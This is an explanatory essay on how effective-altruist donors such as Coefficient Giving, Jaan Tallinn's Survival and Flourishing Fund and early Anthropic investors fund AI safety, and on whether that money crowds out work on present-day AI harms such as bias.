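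Open Philanthropy's *OpenAI — General Support* (2017) is unusually frank about the reasons for the grant. It treats the money as a minor consideration and a say in how OpenAI approached safety as the main benefit. It argues that if transformative AI came within 20 years, OpenAI would probably have far more influence over the outcome than any group that only studied the risks. The grant page also disclosed that Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, two OpenAI researchers, were technical advisers to Open Philanthropy and lived in the same house as Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. Disclosing these ties did not remove the conflict of interest. They gave the funder unusually good information about OpenAI, but also reasons to view it favorably.

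Hoffman (2017), in *An OpenAI board seat is surprisingly expensive*, calculated that Open Philanthropy's grant to OpenAI was larger than all its other AI safety grants combined. He suspected that OpenAI's main benefit was approval from a respected safety funder. If so, the approval may have helped it recruit people who worried about AI risk and would otherwise have stayed away.

It's hard to say whether the board seat made a difference. Karnofsky later told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that the seat let Open Philanthropy help with governance at a crucial early time, and acknowledged that some people think OpenAI has been bad for the world. The forum thread *What did AI safety's specific funding of AGI R&D labs lead to?* quotes the exchange. In another thread, *What happened to the OpenPhil OpenAI board seat*, a commenter pointed out that it is generally hard to establish what any single board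 member changed. OpenAI is now among the leading AI companies, so the bet on its importance was clearly right, but whether the $30 million improved safety is still an open question.

The OpenAI grant is a poor example of money diverted from work on present-day harms. Open Philanthropy wanted close involvement with a leading AI laboratory, and it named OpenAI and Google's DeepMind as the two that best fitted its aim. Without the grant, the money would more plausibly have gone to other work on AI risk than to a group that audits algorithms.

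Open Philanthropy also paid to start the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University in 2019, which studies how new technologies, including AI, affect national security. Its founding director was Jason Matheny, who, according to Gleiberman, had argued since 2006 that reducing existential risk was the most cost-effective way to save lives. Matheny later became president of the RAND Corporation, a large research organisation. Open Philanthropy, whose AI grants commonly back a person as well as an institution, gave RAND another $2.5 million in 2025 to spend as he saw fit.

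The largest of the three grants went to Resolution, a new organisation that researches AI alignment. Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving* lists $108 million outright and $52 million more if Resolution hires well and needs the computing power. Resolution plans to use AI systems to speed up mathematical and experimental work on alignment, and to look for evidence of why the problem is hard. The grant took six weeks from first conversation to confirmation.

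At the $10,000 per life used above, $160 million would save about 16,000 people through global health. To do as well for people alive today, Resolution has to reduce the risk of extinction by two in a million. That sounds like very little, and it is impossible to check whether Resolution has achieved it.

Coefficient Giving is Resolution's only funder for now. In 2017 Open Philanthropy wrote that it was often hesitant to provide too much of any organisation's funding, because the organisation might become dependent on it and answer to nobody else. It was reassured that OpenAI had other sources of revenue. Resolution hopes to find more donors once it has results, but until then Coefficient Giving can decide whether Resolution, one of the best-funded groups in the field, survives.

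### The scale of funding in 2026

Rough estimates from August 2026 put Coefficient Giving's public AI safety grants at about $400 million in 2025, with about $1 billion expected in 2026. The estimates for the field are as follows:

| Funder | 2025 | Expected in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $400 million | $1 billion |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60 million | $350 million |
| OpenAI Foundation | none | $250 million |
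| Macroscopic Ventures | $30 million | $100 million |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35 million | $30 million |
| Schmidt Sciences | $10 million | $20 million |
| Lightcone Commons, Manifund and BlueDot Impact | $6 million | $30 million |
| Total | $541 million | $1.78 billion |

Coefficient Giving's share falls from about 74% to 56%, even as its own grants more than double.

These figures are best guesses from public information. The $400 million leaves out grants that Coefficient Giving hasn't published. The totals count some money twice, because some of these funders give to one another. Longview's $350 million comes from doubling its growth in the first half of 2026, so one big donation in the spring could have inflated it. The table omits two small funds because there was no reliable figure for what they paid out each year.

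The $1.78 billion total also includes money from outside effective altruism and money for work on problems other than existential risk. The OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit that owns a large stake in OpenAI, isn't an effective altruist donor, and its programme includes the effects of AI on young people.

Still, the growth is large. Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* put its 2024 commitments to technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding at $168 million. The $400 million figure may cover a different category, so the exact growth rate is uncertain.

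By the funder's own criteria, this growth weakens the case for AI safety because the field is less neglected. In 2016 Karnofsky could say that almost nobody was funding it. An extra $1 million would now add less than 0.1% to the field's funding. The case for further grants has to rest more on importance and tractability, or on finding areas within the field that are still neglected.

People in the field increasingly say they don't lack money. In *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, a grantmaker says that when Coefficient Giving hires one fewer person to investigate grants, millions of dollars usually sit in an account for another year. EA Funds says the field is short of organisations that can hire people and run projects. It is closing its Long-Term Future Fund, which has made more than 820 grants totalling just under $35 million since 2017, and replacing it with a fund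 for early-stage AI projects. Coefficient Giving has started *Project Tailwind*, a call for people to found new AI safety organisations.

The argument about crowding out is weaker if AI safety money is unspent for lack of people to spend it, because a donor could then pay for some work on bias without cancelling any safety grants. The donor would need staff to evaluate the new grants, but these could be different people from those who evaluate safety grants, with different expertise. A shortage of money is therefore a poor excuse for EA donors to ignore present-day harms. It is an equally poor explanation for why groups working on those harms are short of funds, unless the donors would otherwise have supported them.

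### A billion dollars for global health

What would these donors have supported instead? The best evidence is how they spend the rest of their budget.

In October 2023, Open Philanthropy committed $300 million over three years to GiveWell's recommendations. GiveWell later wrote that it had not expected the support to continue past 2025. But the funder promised $175 million for 2026, and in July 2026 it raised this to $1 billion. By comparison, GiveWell made $418 million in grants from all its donors in 2025 (GiveWell 2026). Before the 2026 commitment, an observer in 2024 could reasonably have suspected that AI funding was replacing malaria funding.

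Some of this money went into the largest grant in the funder's history, for the Against Malaria Foundation's bednets in the Democratic Republic of the Congo. Coefficient Giving provided $212 million and GiveWell another $64 million. That is more than Resolution will get even if it meets every condition.

Coefficient Giving's *Increasing Our 2026 Allocation to GiveWell’s Recommendations to $1 Billion* (2026) calls the increase "a one-off surge", made mainly because the funder expects to have much more to give in the coming years and wants charities to grow in time to use it. That expectation depends on the value of "some extremely volatile assets", and Moskovitz was an early investor in the AI company Anthropic. To spend so much at once, the funder lowered its standard for health projects, which can now cost $100 per year of healthy life instead of about $50.

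The funder's beliefs about AI were a second reason. It expects that if transformative AI arrives soon and goes well, the world will become so much richer that there will be less need for aid, so it makes sense to spend on global health now, while people need it most. This is the opposite of what one would expect if concern about AI simply drew money away from the poor, although the funder would otherwise have given some of this money later.

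Funding for AI safety and for GiveWell's recommendations is growing, with about $1 billion for each in 2026. They still compete, since every dollar for Resolution could have bought bednets. At $10,000 per life, the $400 million that Coefficient Giving granted for AI safety in 2025 could have saved about 40,000 people. Anyone who thinks the AI grants will achieve nothing should find that number appalling. The AI budget grew alongside total giving, which rose more than 50% to over $1 billion in 2025, according to *2025 Letter from the CEO* (Berger, 2026).

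The comparison is more awkward for critics who worry about hallucination and bias, because this donor's other large cause is reducing child mortality. If Coefficient Giving closed its AI programme, the money would most likely go to GiveWell's charities, followed perhaps by pandemic preparedness and farm animal welfare. A group that studies hiring algorithms would have to show that its work could compete with charities that provide a healthy year of life for $100. The funder has issued a call for proposals on AI and global health, but that too judges AI by its effects on the world's poorest people. The evidence on funding therefore suggests that this donor neglects present-day AI harms, but that its AI safety grants do not divert much money from work on them.

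### Recruiting researchers

Money can also influence what talented people work on. The most detailed study of how this happens in AI safety is by Shazeda Ahmed and her co-authors, in the journal *First Monday*. *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power* (Hendrix, 2024) describes the journal's special issue on AI and power, which included such work. The issue's editors argued that a small group of wealthy industrialists limits what mainstream computer science publications can discuss.

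*Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (Ahmed et al., 2024) describes AI safety as an "epistemic community", a group with shared values and shared ways of producing knowledge. It examines four places where this community forms: online forums and career advice, AI forecasting, research papers, and prize competitions. It illustrates the process with an imaginary computer science student who is interested in ethics. She joins a student group, reads Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, follows the online debates and takes a job at a company that builds language models. At each step she makes new friends and finds new reasons to believe that extinction is the most important problem. Then she discovers that the same community is influencing companies, universities and governments.

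This student is the kind of person the critics have in mind. She started with a general interest in the ethics of technology and might have studied discrimination if a different group had recruited her. But she is hypothetical, and Ahmed and colleagues chose not to examine AI ethics in depth. They explain how the safety community attracts and keeps people, but do not estimate how many it draws away from other fields.

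The funder's own evidence strongly suggests that recruitment works. Asya wrote *The case for AI safety capacity building work* as a member of the Coefficient Giving team that tries to bring people into the field. In 2025 the team gave more than $150 million to recipients including student groups, fellowships, conferences and the careers organisation 80,000 Hours. Her basic argument is that persuading one equally talented friend to spend a career on a problem can almost double your lifetime impact.

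In 2023 the team surveyed 329 people who worked on global catastrophic risks or seemed likely to. It asked them to name the four most important influences on their careers, without offering a list. Sixty percent named at least one programme or organisation that the team was funding. University groups were named most often, by 25%, followed by 80,000 Hours at 20% and effective altruism conferences at 12%. Eleven percent named Yudkowsky's writing.

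These numbers probably overstate the effect. The funder was evaluating its own grants, and it surveyed people who had joined the field or were close to it, so it missed students who attended a few meetings and lost interest. Some people who were already worried about AI might also have joined the field without these programmes. Still, the programmes very likely changed some people's minds, and Coefficient Giving funds them because it thinks they do.

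Asya's post gives some evidence of what the recruits would have done otherwise. It includes eight short career histories, which Claude summarised and she lightly edited. None of the eight people is described as leaving a career in AI ethics. One man moved from climate activism to modelling nuclear winter during a physics PhD, and then to AI safety. Another trained in cognitive science and machine learning, with AI safety in mind from his first week at university. A third had worked as a film and television actor, and one woman had spent some time as a web developer. Several had worried about superintelligence since they were teenagers.

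These eight people are a small and friendly sample, since a grantmaker picked them because they do work she admires. Their stories suggest that AI safety draws people away from physics, ordinary machine learning and other effective altruist causes more than from research on bias. There may still be many students like the imaginary one, since someone with no firm plans at 19 wouldn't have an earlier career to give up.

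Salaries could make the competition more direct. Resolution says it will pay well above what academics and nonprofit staff usually earn. A specialist in testing language models could use many of the same skills to study hidden goals or racial bias, and a group funded by small grants would struggle to match Resolution's pay. But AI companies pay even more, so ethics groups would have trouble keeping these specialists even if every safety nonprofit closed.

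Recruitment doesn't always steer people away from present-day harms. BlueDot Impact, one of the team's biggest grantees, has used an introductory reading on AI risk that covers discrimination, copyright, worker exploitation and loss of privacy before catastrophes. Some effective altruists consider that a mistake, because newcomers may finish the course without understanding what existential risk is.

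Another worry is that people who recruit, fund and advise one another will make the same mistakes. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity* suggests that by building their own intellectual world, researchers escaped some of academia's faults but may have lost some of its strengths. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) responds to Ahmed and colleagues by proposing a code of conduct that would require researchers to share their materials publicly, document their claims and disclose the results of attempts to break their systems, so that outsiders could challenge their work. Such rules would help with weak research but would have less effect on the choice of topics, because a researcher can follow every rule and still never consider studying a hiring tool.

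## Jaan Tallinn and the Future of Life Institute

Jaan Tallinn, an Estonian programmer and one of Skype's founding engineers, was funding work on AI risk several years before Open Philanthropy made its first grant in the field. He later helped found and fund the Future of Life Institute and the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge, work that put him on TIME magazine's 2026 list of influential philanthropists, according to Estonian World's *Estonian tech pioneer Jaan Tallinn named to the TIME100 Philanthropy list* (2026).

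The introduction to Effective Altruism Global's *Jaan Tallinn Fireside Chat (2018)* describes Tallinn as "an effective altruist for many years". His interest in AI is older than the movement's name. Nathan Labenz, who moderated the chat, recalled meeting him about eight years earlier, when Tallinn had recently finished with Skype and was giving a talk at the Singularity Summit.

In *Jaan Tallinn's Philanthropic Pledge* (2020), Tallinn publicly committed to giving from 2020 to 2024, with the amount tied to the price of ether, a cryptocurrency. For 2024 he owed $42 million, or 20,000 times ether's lowest price that year, $2,100. *Jaan Tallinn's 2024 Philanthropy Overview* (2025) reports $51 million in grants, plus $2 million for administration and software. A reader asked whether he planned to spend his fortune before advanced AI arrived. Tallinn replied that he had no plan, and that even if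 he knew money would stop mattering in two years, it was "not obvious at all what to spend it on". Like the grantmakers at Coefficient Giving, he seems to be limited more by a lack of good projects than by a lack of money.

Tallinn has sometimes paid for work on present-day harms. In 2020 he gave 350 ether, worth very roughly $150,000 at the time, to Faculty AI, a London company he had previously backed. Fortune (2020) called the gift unusual, partly because it was for problems such as algorithmic bias, lack of transparency and data privacy rather than superhuman intelligence.

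### How the S-process works

The Survival and Flourishing Fund started in 2019 with about $2 million that came originally from Tallinn. It calls itself a "virtual fund", because it mostly collects and evaluates applications so that donors can decide where to give. Its subject is the long-term survival and flourishing of sentient life. Tallinn's priorities guide the people who assess applications, but they can support other things. (The fund keeps a donor-advised fund at the Silicon Valley Community Foundation, so the foundation's place on LawZero's list of backers could be Tallinn's money appearing twice.)

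Tallinn and four other people developed the fund's method, the S-process, in which the "S" stands for simulation. The fund's descriptions of it, in *S-Process for making grant recommendations*, and in the results of a round in Survival and Flourishing Fund (2023), come down to five steps:

1. The fund and its donors choose between four and twelve assessors.
2. Each assessor looks through the applications and estimates how much value each further dollar would add for each applicant. The first $50,000 might pay for a group's only researcher, while the tenth might pay for a nicer office.
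3. Software gives the assessors turns. On each turn it assigns some money to the applicant for whom that assessor thinks the next dollar would do the most good.
4. The assessors vote on which applications to discuss, argue about them and change their estimates, and the software recalculates. This goes on until the end of the last meeting.
5. The donor makes similar estimates about the assessors, to set how much money each of them directs. He can also adjust the final amounts or refuse a grant.

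In this example with invented numbers, Ana and Ben have $60,000 to distribute in $10,000 portions between two applicants, a safety laboratory and a group that audits hiring tools for bias. Each number is the value an assessor puts on an applicant's next portion, regardless of who assigned the earlier ones.

| Assessor and applicant | 1st portion | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | 5th |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
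| Ana, safety laboratory | 10 | 8 | 5 | 3 | 2 |
| Ana, bias group | 4 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Ben, safety laboratory | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Ben, bias group | 9 | 7 | 5 | 2 | 1 |

Suppose the donor trusts them equally and they alternate. Ana gives her first portion to the laboratory, because 10 is more than 4. Ben gives his to the bias group, because 9 is more than the 2 he would get from a second portion for the laboratory. They go on like this for two more rounds, and each applicant ends up with $30,000.

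If the donor trusts Ana more and gives her four turns and Ben two, the laboratory gets $40,000 and the bias group $20,000. If the donor ignores Ben, Ana gives the first three portions to the laboratory and the next to the bias group, because she values the bias group's first portion (4) more than the laboratory's fourth (3). Her last two portions go to the laboratory, so the split is $50,000 to $10,000. Across the three cases, the donor shifted $20,000 between the applicants by changing only how much weight to give Ana and Ben, whose opinions of the applicants stayed the same.

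The fund says its process generally favours applicants that at least one assessor is excited about over those that everybody likes a little. In 2025 the fertility company Ovelle Bio got $667,000 even though its entry carries two asterisks, which the fund uses when assessors publicly disown a grant. So a group that studies discrimination can get a grant without winning over a whole committee of people worried about extinction, as long as one assessor is enthusiastic and a donor lets that assessor direct a meaningful amount of money.

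To reach the assessors, an application also normally needs a preliminary "speculation grant" from someone chosen by Tallinn or an adviser to the fund. Survival and Flourishing Fund (2026) reassures applicants that over 95% of the applications evaluated in past rounds had received one. But an application without one would usually not have been evaluated, so the figure is weak evidence that these grants are easy to get.

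### Fairness and freedom

In 2024 the fund added two groups of three assessors, one for fairness and one for freedom, alongside its six main assessors. It worried that people associate fairness with the left and freedom with the right, so a committee seeking consensus might support neither. All the assessors can consider any eligible application.

Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2024 S-Process Grant Round Application Announcement* (2024) lists four objectives for the fairness assessors: to empower the global majority, resist monopolies in advanced AI, prevent conflicts and abuses of power based on unfair discrimination, and make the control and benefits of AI more inclusive. The freedom objectives are to protect free speech, individual liberties such as privacy, and the sovereignty of self-governing territories. The same objectives applied in 2025, when the University of Southern California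 advertised them to its faculty in *Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) S-Process Grant* (2025).

Some of these objectives are close to the concerns of AI ethics researchers, but the fund also connects them to preventing catastrophe. *S-Process Tracks* calls AI that serves fairness and freedom "an indispensable stepping-stone to mitigating future risks to humanity", as well as a moral duty in its own right.

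For 2025 the fund planned to spend the same amount through each of the two groups, according to Survival and Flourishing Fund (2025). It did not turn out that way. Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) gives these totals:

| Assessors | Number | Planned | Recommended | Average per assessor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main | 6 | $6–12 million | $14.97 million | $2.5 million |
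| Freedom | 3 | $2–4 million | $13.99 million | $4.7 million |
| Fairness | 3 | $2–4 million | $1.80 million | $0.6 million |
| Simulated average of all assessors | – | – | $3.58 million | – |

The freedom assessors directed almost eight times as much money as the fairness assessors. The fairness assessors may have seen less value in giving more to the applicants, which would point to a shortage of applications they liked, or Tallinn may have chosen to defer to them less. The published totals don't separate these two explanations.

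The labels are also a poor guide to what the money was for. The freedom assessors' three largest recommendations were $1.56 million for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, $1 million for PIBBSS, which trains AI safety researchers, and $749,000 for a RAND centre on technology and security. None of these is mainly a civil liberties group. (Two of the main assessors, Malo Bourgon and Nate Soares, run the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. The main assessors recommended only $46,000 for it.)

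The fairness assessors' largest recommendation was $318,000 for the Centre for the Governance of AI, which works on policy for advanced AI. Their next largest were $195,000 for the AI & Democracy Foundation and $170,000 each for FAR AI, a safety research organisation, and Angelina Wang's laboratory at Cornell University. Wang studies fairness in AI systems, and her laboratory is the only one of these recipients that AlgorithmWatch would easily recognise as working on the same problem. It received less than a tenth of what the fairness assessors gave out.

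### What 88 grants paid for

The 2025 round is a good test of the charge of neglect because the fund published the amount of every grant. It recommended 88 grants totaling $34.33 million, all funded by Tallinn. The stated purpose of nearly every grant is "general support", so the classification below is based on each recipient's main work.

| Main subject of the recipient's work | Grants | Amount | Share of money |
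|---|---|---|---|
| Existential risk | 58 | $25,587,000 | 74.5% |
| Both existential risk and present-day harms | 8 | $3,367,000 | 9.8% |
| Present-day harms | 1 | $170,000 | 0.5% |
| Neither, or unclear | 21 | $5,210,950 | 15.2% |
| Total | 88 | $34,334,950 | 100% |

The first row includes about $2.3 million for work on pandemics. The single grant for present-day harms is the one to Wang's laboratory.

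The eight recipients in the second row are the Tarbell Center for AI Journalism, CivAI, Encode, the Center for Humane Technology, The Future Society, the AI Standards Lab, the AI & Democracy Foundation, and a collaboration with Berkeley's Center for Long-Term Cybersecurity. CivAI, for instance, shows officials how easily someone can use AI to fake a voice or write a scam email, and demonstrates more dangerous abilities. Encode has campaigned against deepfakes and for laws on catastrophic risk.

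The fourth row combines the forecasting website Metaculus ($750,000), a think tank with a broad interest in technology policy ($777,000), a longevity project, some mathematics, and several small recipients that are hard to classify.

Other people would classify some recipients differently. Four in the first row also do work on governance, access or human values that could count as "both": the Centre for the Governance of AI, the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, the Centre for AI Security and Access, and the Meaning Alignment Institute. Moving them would raise the second row to 14%. Even if a dozen of these classifications were changed, most of the money would still have gone to existential risk and very little to groups that work only on harms AI does now.

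The fourth row weakens the argument that Tallinn specialises in extinction and so can't be expected to fund research on hiring tools. His assessors and the fund were also willing to support work on fertility, longevity and metaphysics. Ovelle Bio alone got almost four times as much as Wang's laboratory.

The Survival and Flourishing Fund's list of grants includes a few more examples from other years. In 2023 Tallinn gave $178,000 to AI Forensics, which investigates the algorithms of large platforms. In 2024 he gave $365,000 for the work of Emma Pierson, a computer scientist at Berkeley who studies inequality and health, and $75,000 to FAccT, the main academic conference on fairness and accountability in computing. He also gave $1 million to the foundation behind the private messaging app Signal. The FAccT grant probably matters a lot to an academic conference, but in the same year Tallinn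 gave 53 times as much, $4 million, to Yoshua Bengio's institute, Mila, for a programme called Safe AI for Humanity.

Tallinn spends little on present-day harms, but nothing in the grants suggests that he used to spend more and then moved the money. Before there was a fairness group, people working on these harms had even less reason to apply to his fund. His grants outside AI suggest that if he lost interest in AI, he would support pandemic prevention, forecasting and unusual science before audits of algorithms.

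Matching pledges, which Tallinn pays only if other people donate too, are the part of his giving most likely to crowd out other work. About $9.7 million of the money recommended in 2025 took this form, including $1.39 million for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. At the matching rates the fund gives as examples (0.5, 1 and 3), recipients would have to raise between $3.2 million and $19.4 million from others to claim all of it. The fund sensibly wants its recipients to depend less on one donor, but the pledges are also meant to influence where other people give. Whether work on bias loses any money depends on who responds. A donor who gives to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute because of a matching offer was probably already worried about AI takeover.

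### A second donor in 2026

The fund estimated that it would distribute $20 million to $40 million across all its rounds for 2026, including three new rounds of $2 million to $4 million each for climate change, animal welfare and human self-enhancement. The organisers said they wanted to support causes that might not have found funding in earlier rounds. Present-day AI harms did not get their own round, although the fairness assessors continued.

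The main round alone then came to $63.64 million, more than twice the top of its estimated range of $14 million to $28 million. The reason was a second donor, Dustin Moskovitz, who also funds Coefficient Giving. The published grants add up to about $34 million from Tallinn, including matching pledges, and $29 million from Moskovitz. Tallinn's contribution was almost the same as in 2025, so nearly all the growth came from Moskovitz.

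This makes the field's funding more concentrated than a list of funders suggests. A group that Coefficient Giving turned down could once apply to Tallinn's fund for a different donor's money. Different assessors would still judge its application, which may matter most, but some of the money now comes from the same fortune as Coefficient Giving's.

The 2026 list again includes some recipients outside the usual safety organisations. Tallinn gave $142,000 to the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law, which defends civil liberties, and $170,000 to Civic Machines, a laboratory at the Technical University of Munich. He also gave just over $1 million to PauseAI Global, a protest group that wants to halt development of the most powerful systems, and Moskovitz added $480,000.

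### The Future of Life Institute

Tallinn founded the Future of Life Institute in 2014 with the physicists Max Tegmark and Anthony Aguirre, the AI researcher Viktoriya Krakovna, and Meia Chita-Tegmark. In January 2015 Elon Musk gave it $10 million for research on keeping AI beneficial. That July the institute awarded about $7 million to 37 projects, chosen from almost 300 applications.

Those first grants covered a broader range of work than the institute later became known for. Some funded research on controlling superintelligent systems. Others funded Michael Webb at Stanford to study the economic effects of AI, and Manuela Veloso at Carnegie Mellon to work on AI that can explain its decisions to people, which would clearly be useful to a rejected job applicant, for example.

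The institute became rich in 2021, when Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, gave it Shiba Inu coins worth about $665 million on paper, or 19 times Tallinn's 2025 round. Selling that many coins pushes the price down, so the gift was worth less in cash, but it still changed what the institute could do. Neither Musk nor Buterin gave through an effective altruist foundation, so not all of the institute's spending should be counted as the movement's money.

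The institute made some of its grants through the Survival and Flourishing Fund. In the second half of 2023, the institute gave $1.55 million this way to four organisations. The largest amount, $769,000, went to the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank on extreme risks. In a 2024 round, the institute gave another $1 million to five recipients for work on computer chips with built-in limits on their use. By the same classification as before, $365,000 of this $2.55 million went to The Future Society, which works on both kinds of problem, and the rest concerned existential risk. These nine grants are a small sample of what the institute funds.

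The institute has also funded work on a present-day harm through a grant for a database of political deepfakes at Purdue University. The database records fake images, audio and video of politicians so that researchers can study who makes them and why. Deepfakes already deceive people, so the project is useful even if no one ever builds a superintelligent machine.

The institute's public campaigns have mostly been about the most powerful AI systems. It organised the March 2023 letter that called for a pause in training them. In October 2025 it published the *Statement on Superintelligence*, which called for a ban on developing AI that would outperform people at essentially all mental tasks. The ban would last until there was broad scientific agreement that such AI could be built safely and under control, and strong public support for building it. The signatories included Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton,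 Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak, the right-wing strategist Steve Bannon and Prince Harry.

The statement's introduction mentions extinction last, after the loss of jobs, freedom, civil liberties and human control. Critics of AI companies therefore have several reasons to sign it without accepting any estimate of the chance of extinction. But the proposed ban covers only systems that do not exist yet, so it would not take biased hiring tools off the market or stop lawyers from using chatbots that invent court cases.

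## Donors who hold shares in Anthropic

Tallinn and Moskovitz, who paid for the Survival and Flourishing Fund's main round in 2026, were also early investors in Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Critics see a conflict of interest because these donors support groups that judge AI companies and campaign for laws to control them, while the money they can give depends partly on Anthropic's value. The problem grew in November 2026, when Anthropic sold shares to the public and its founders and many of its employees became very rich prospective donors.

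### The early investors

Tallinn led Anthropic's first funding round in 2021, which raised $124 million. Moskovitz also invested, as did Eric Schmidt, whose Schmidt Sciences later backed LawZero. Tallinn has described his policy as, roughly, investing in AI and spending the proceeds on AI safety. He thinks Anthropic's founders could have raised the same amount elsewhere, but he didn't want investors who cared mainly about profit to have much influence at the start. He has also admitted that investing signals approval, which made him hesitate. If he is right, his investment did little to speed up AI and left him with more money for safety research. He could still be tempted to favour groups that criticise Anthropic less.

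The cryptocurrency exchange FTX made by far the largest early investment in Anthropic, buying about $500 million of non-voting shares. FTX's founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, was one of EA's main donors.

Moskovitz invested on the advice of Karnofsky, who now works at Anthropic and is married to its president, Daniela Amodei. Moskovitz and Tuna have since moved a $500 million stake into a nonprofit vehicle that will reinvest the returns, according to Fortune's *Meet the millennial Meta cofounder and ex-journalist wife* (2025). Their spokesperson said they didn't want to profit personally, but the couple hasn't disclosed which nonprofit holds the shares, as Pollard (2026) reported in *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*. Anthropic's valuation rose from $380 billion in February 2026 to about $1.5 trillion in November, so the stake is probably worth several times $500 million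 if the nonprofit has kept it.

The transfer changes less than it seems to, because Moskovitz and Tuna had already promised to give away most of their fortune. Anthropic's success would mostly have given them a bigger budget for grants, and presumably it still would.

Anthropic's seven founders are the largest holders of the four, with about 1.69 billion shares together. Some have old ties to EA. Dario Amodei, the chief executive, wrote a guest post about his donations for GiveWell's blog in 2010, and he and co-founder Jack Clark signed the Giving What We Can pledge. The Amodeis have since distanced themselves from the movement, so the founders' future giving may not all be EA money.

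### The FTX Future Fund

Bankman-Fried's foundation launched the FTX Future Fund in February 2022 to pay for longtermist projects, with MacAskill as an adviser. The fund planned to spend at least $100 million that year. By the end of June it had made 262 grants and investments, worth about $132 million, for work on AI, pandemics and many other subjects.

The Future Fund's AI grants included $5 million for Ought, which was building a research assistant from language models, and $1.25 million for the Alignment Research Center. The Center for AI Safety, which published the 2023 statement on extinction, received $6.5 million from FTX. In September 2022 the Future Fund also offered prizes of up to $1.5 million to anyone who could substantially change its estimates of the risk from AI.

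In early November, customers rushed to withdraw their deposits from FTX, which couldn't repay them because Bankman-Fried had used their money elsewhere. The Future Fund's staff resigned on 10 November, and FTX filed for bankruptcy the next day. Some charities had hired people or signed leases expecting grants that never arrived.

Charities that had received their grants risked having to return money they might already have spent on salaries. Under American bankruptcy law, the people winding up a company can demand the return of gifts it made while it was insolvent, because that money should have gone to its creditors. Effective Ventures, then the parent organisation of the Centre for Effective Altruism, agreed to pay back $26.8 million, everything it had received from FTX in 2022. The Alignment Research Center said it would return its grant because the money morally belonged to FTX's customers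 or creditors.

FTX's administrators sold most of its Anthropic shares for $884 million in 2024 and used the proceeds to repay the customers FTX had defrauded, as Fortune (2025) reported. They sold the rest for about $450 million a few months later. EA's supporters might have expected the investment to pay for decades of grants.

EA lost money and much of its reputation when FTX collapsed in November 2022. Open Philanthropy paused most new longtermist commitments that month while it worked out how much more selective to be, since FTX's money was gone and Moskovitz's fortune had shrunk. A court later sentenced Bankman-Fried to 25 years in prison. The movement still faces accusations that it enabled him, according to Semafor's *Tech IPOs set up windfall for effective-altruist philanthropy* (2026). Alexander Berger, Coefficient Giving's chief executive, says the EA label "definitely has a lot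 of baggage".

Cameron Meyer Shorb, who runs an animal welfare charity with ties to EA, told Pollard that effective altruists have learned not to rely too much on any one funder. AI safety groups have been slow or unable to apply this lesson, and still depend heavily on Coefficient Giving.

When FTX collapsed, a large source of money for work on existential risk vanished within days. If that money had been drawing donors and researchers away from work on bias, groups that study bias should then have found it easier to raise funds and hire. But OpenAI released ChatGPT less than three weeks after the collapse, which makes any such effect very hard to detect.

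### Pledged, projected and paid

Anthropic priced its shares at $83 on 18 November 2026 and raised $81.3 billion. The table shows the value of the main charitable commitments at that price, using figures from Canelakes's *'Voluntary, revocable'* (2026). The two rows about employees use estimates by the news site TechCrunch.

| Commitment | Status in late November 2026 | Value at $83 a share |
|---|---|---|
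| Anthropic's Public Benefit Fund | Shares transferred, no date for any grants | $70 billion |
| Employees' shares | Pledged | $20 billion |
| Anthropic's match for employees | Promised | $46 billion |
| Founders' 80% | Pledged, revocable | $112 billion |
| Total | | $248 billion |

The Public Benefit Fund holds 5% of Anthropic's shares, but Anthropic wholly owns the fund, so the shares haven't yet gone to anyone independent. Anthropic's board may add another 2% of the company for every 50% rise in value above a baseline, reportedly the $83 offer price. The first rise would take the shares to $124.50. By 4 December they were trading about 45% above the offer price.

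About half of Anthropic's staff take part in the employee programme. Anthropic adds three shares for each one pledged by longer-serving employees, so an engineer who gives $1 million can direct $4 million to charity. Newer employees get a one-for-one match. Many of them can't sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027.

The founders' pledge is the largest and the least certain. In its flotation filing, Anthropic calls the pledges "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent, and the founders haven't decided when to give or to whom. They could give the shares away without losing voting control, though a separate trust can appoint most of the board. A special share gives the founders 50.1% of the votes on most matters, and each founder has a say in how to cast those votes as long as they hold at least 2% of their original shares, as Sataua explained in *Anthropic’s founders’ 80%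 giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion* (2026).

Very little of this money has reached anyone. Anthropic has paid $40 million this year to Public First Action, which campaigns for AI safeguards, but that is political spending. It has also promised $50 million to a donor-advised fund for charities in the San Francisco area. The first $500,000 has gone to four recipients, including a food bank and a firefighters' toy programme.

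Berger's projection of about $40 billion a year in new American giving covers OpenAI as well as Anthropic. It builds on an essay by Nan Ransohoff of the payments company Stripe, who estimated that the two companies' stock market listings would create $370 billion in philanthropic assets. In Asterisk's *What should we do about all this AI money?*, Berger rounds this to perhaps $400 billion and thinks the donors might spend about 10% of it a year. He told Smith (2026), in *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*, that this would be like adding four or five Gates Foundations. It would still be less than a tenth of what Americans already give.

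The 10% is the weaker of his two numbers. Rob Reich, a political theorist at Stanford, replied to Berger that even wealthy people have tended to give only 1% or 1.5% a year. At that rate, $400 billion would produce $4 billion to $6 billion a year. At 5%, the minimum payout for American private foundations, it would produce $20 billion a year. Reich expects wealth advisers to steer new donors into donor-advised funds, which have no minimum payout, though Berger believes these funds pay out about 20% a year on average. Reich also argues that people who expect AI to end scarcity within 20 years should want to give soon, while money can still help.

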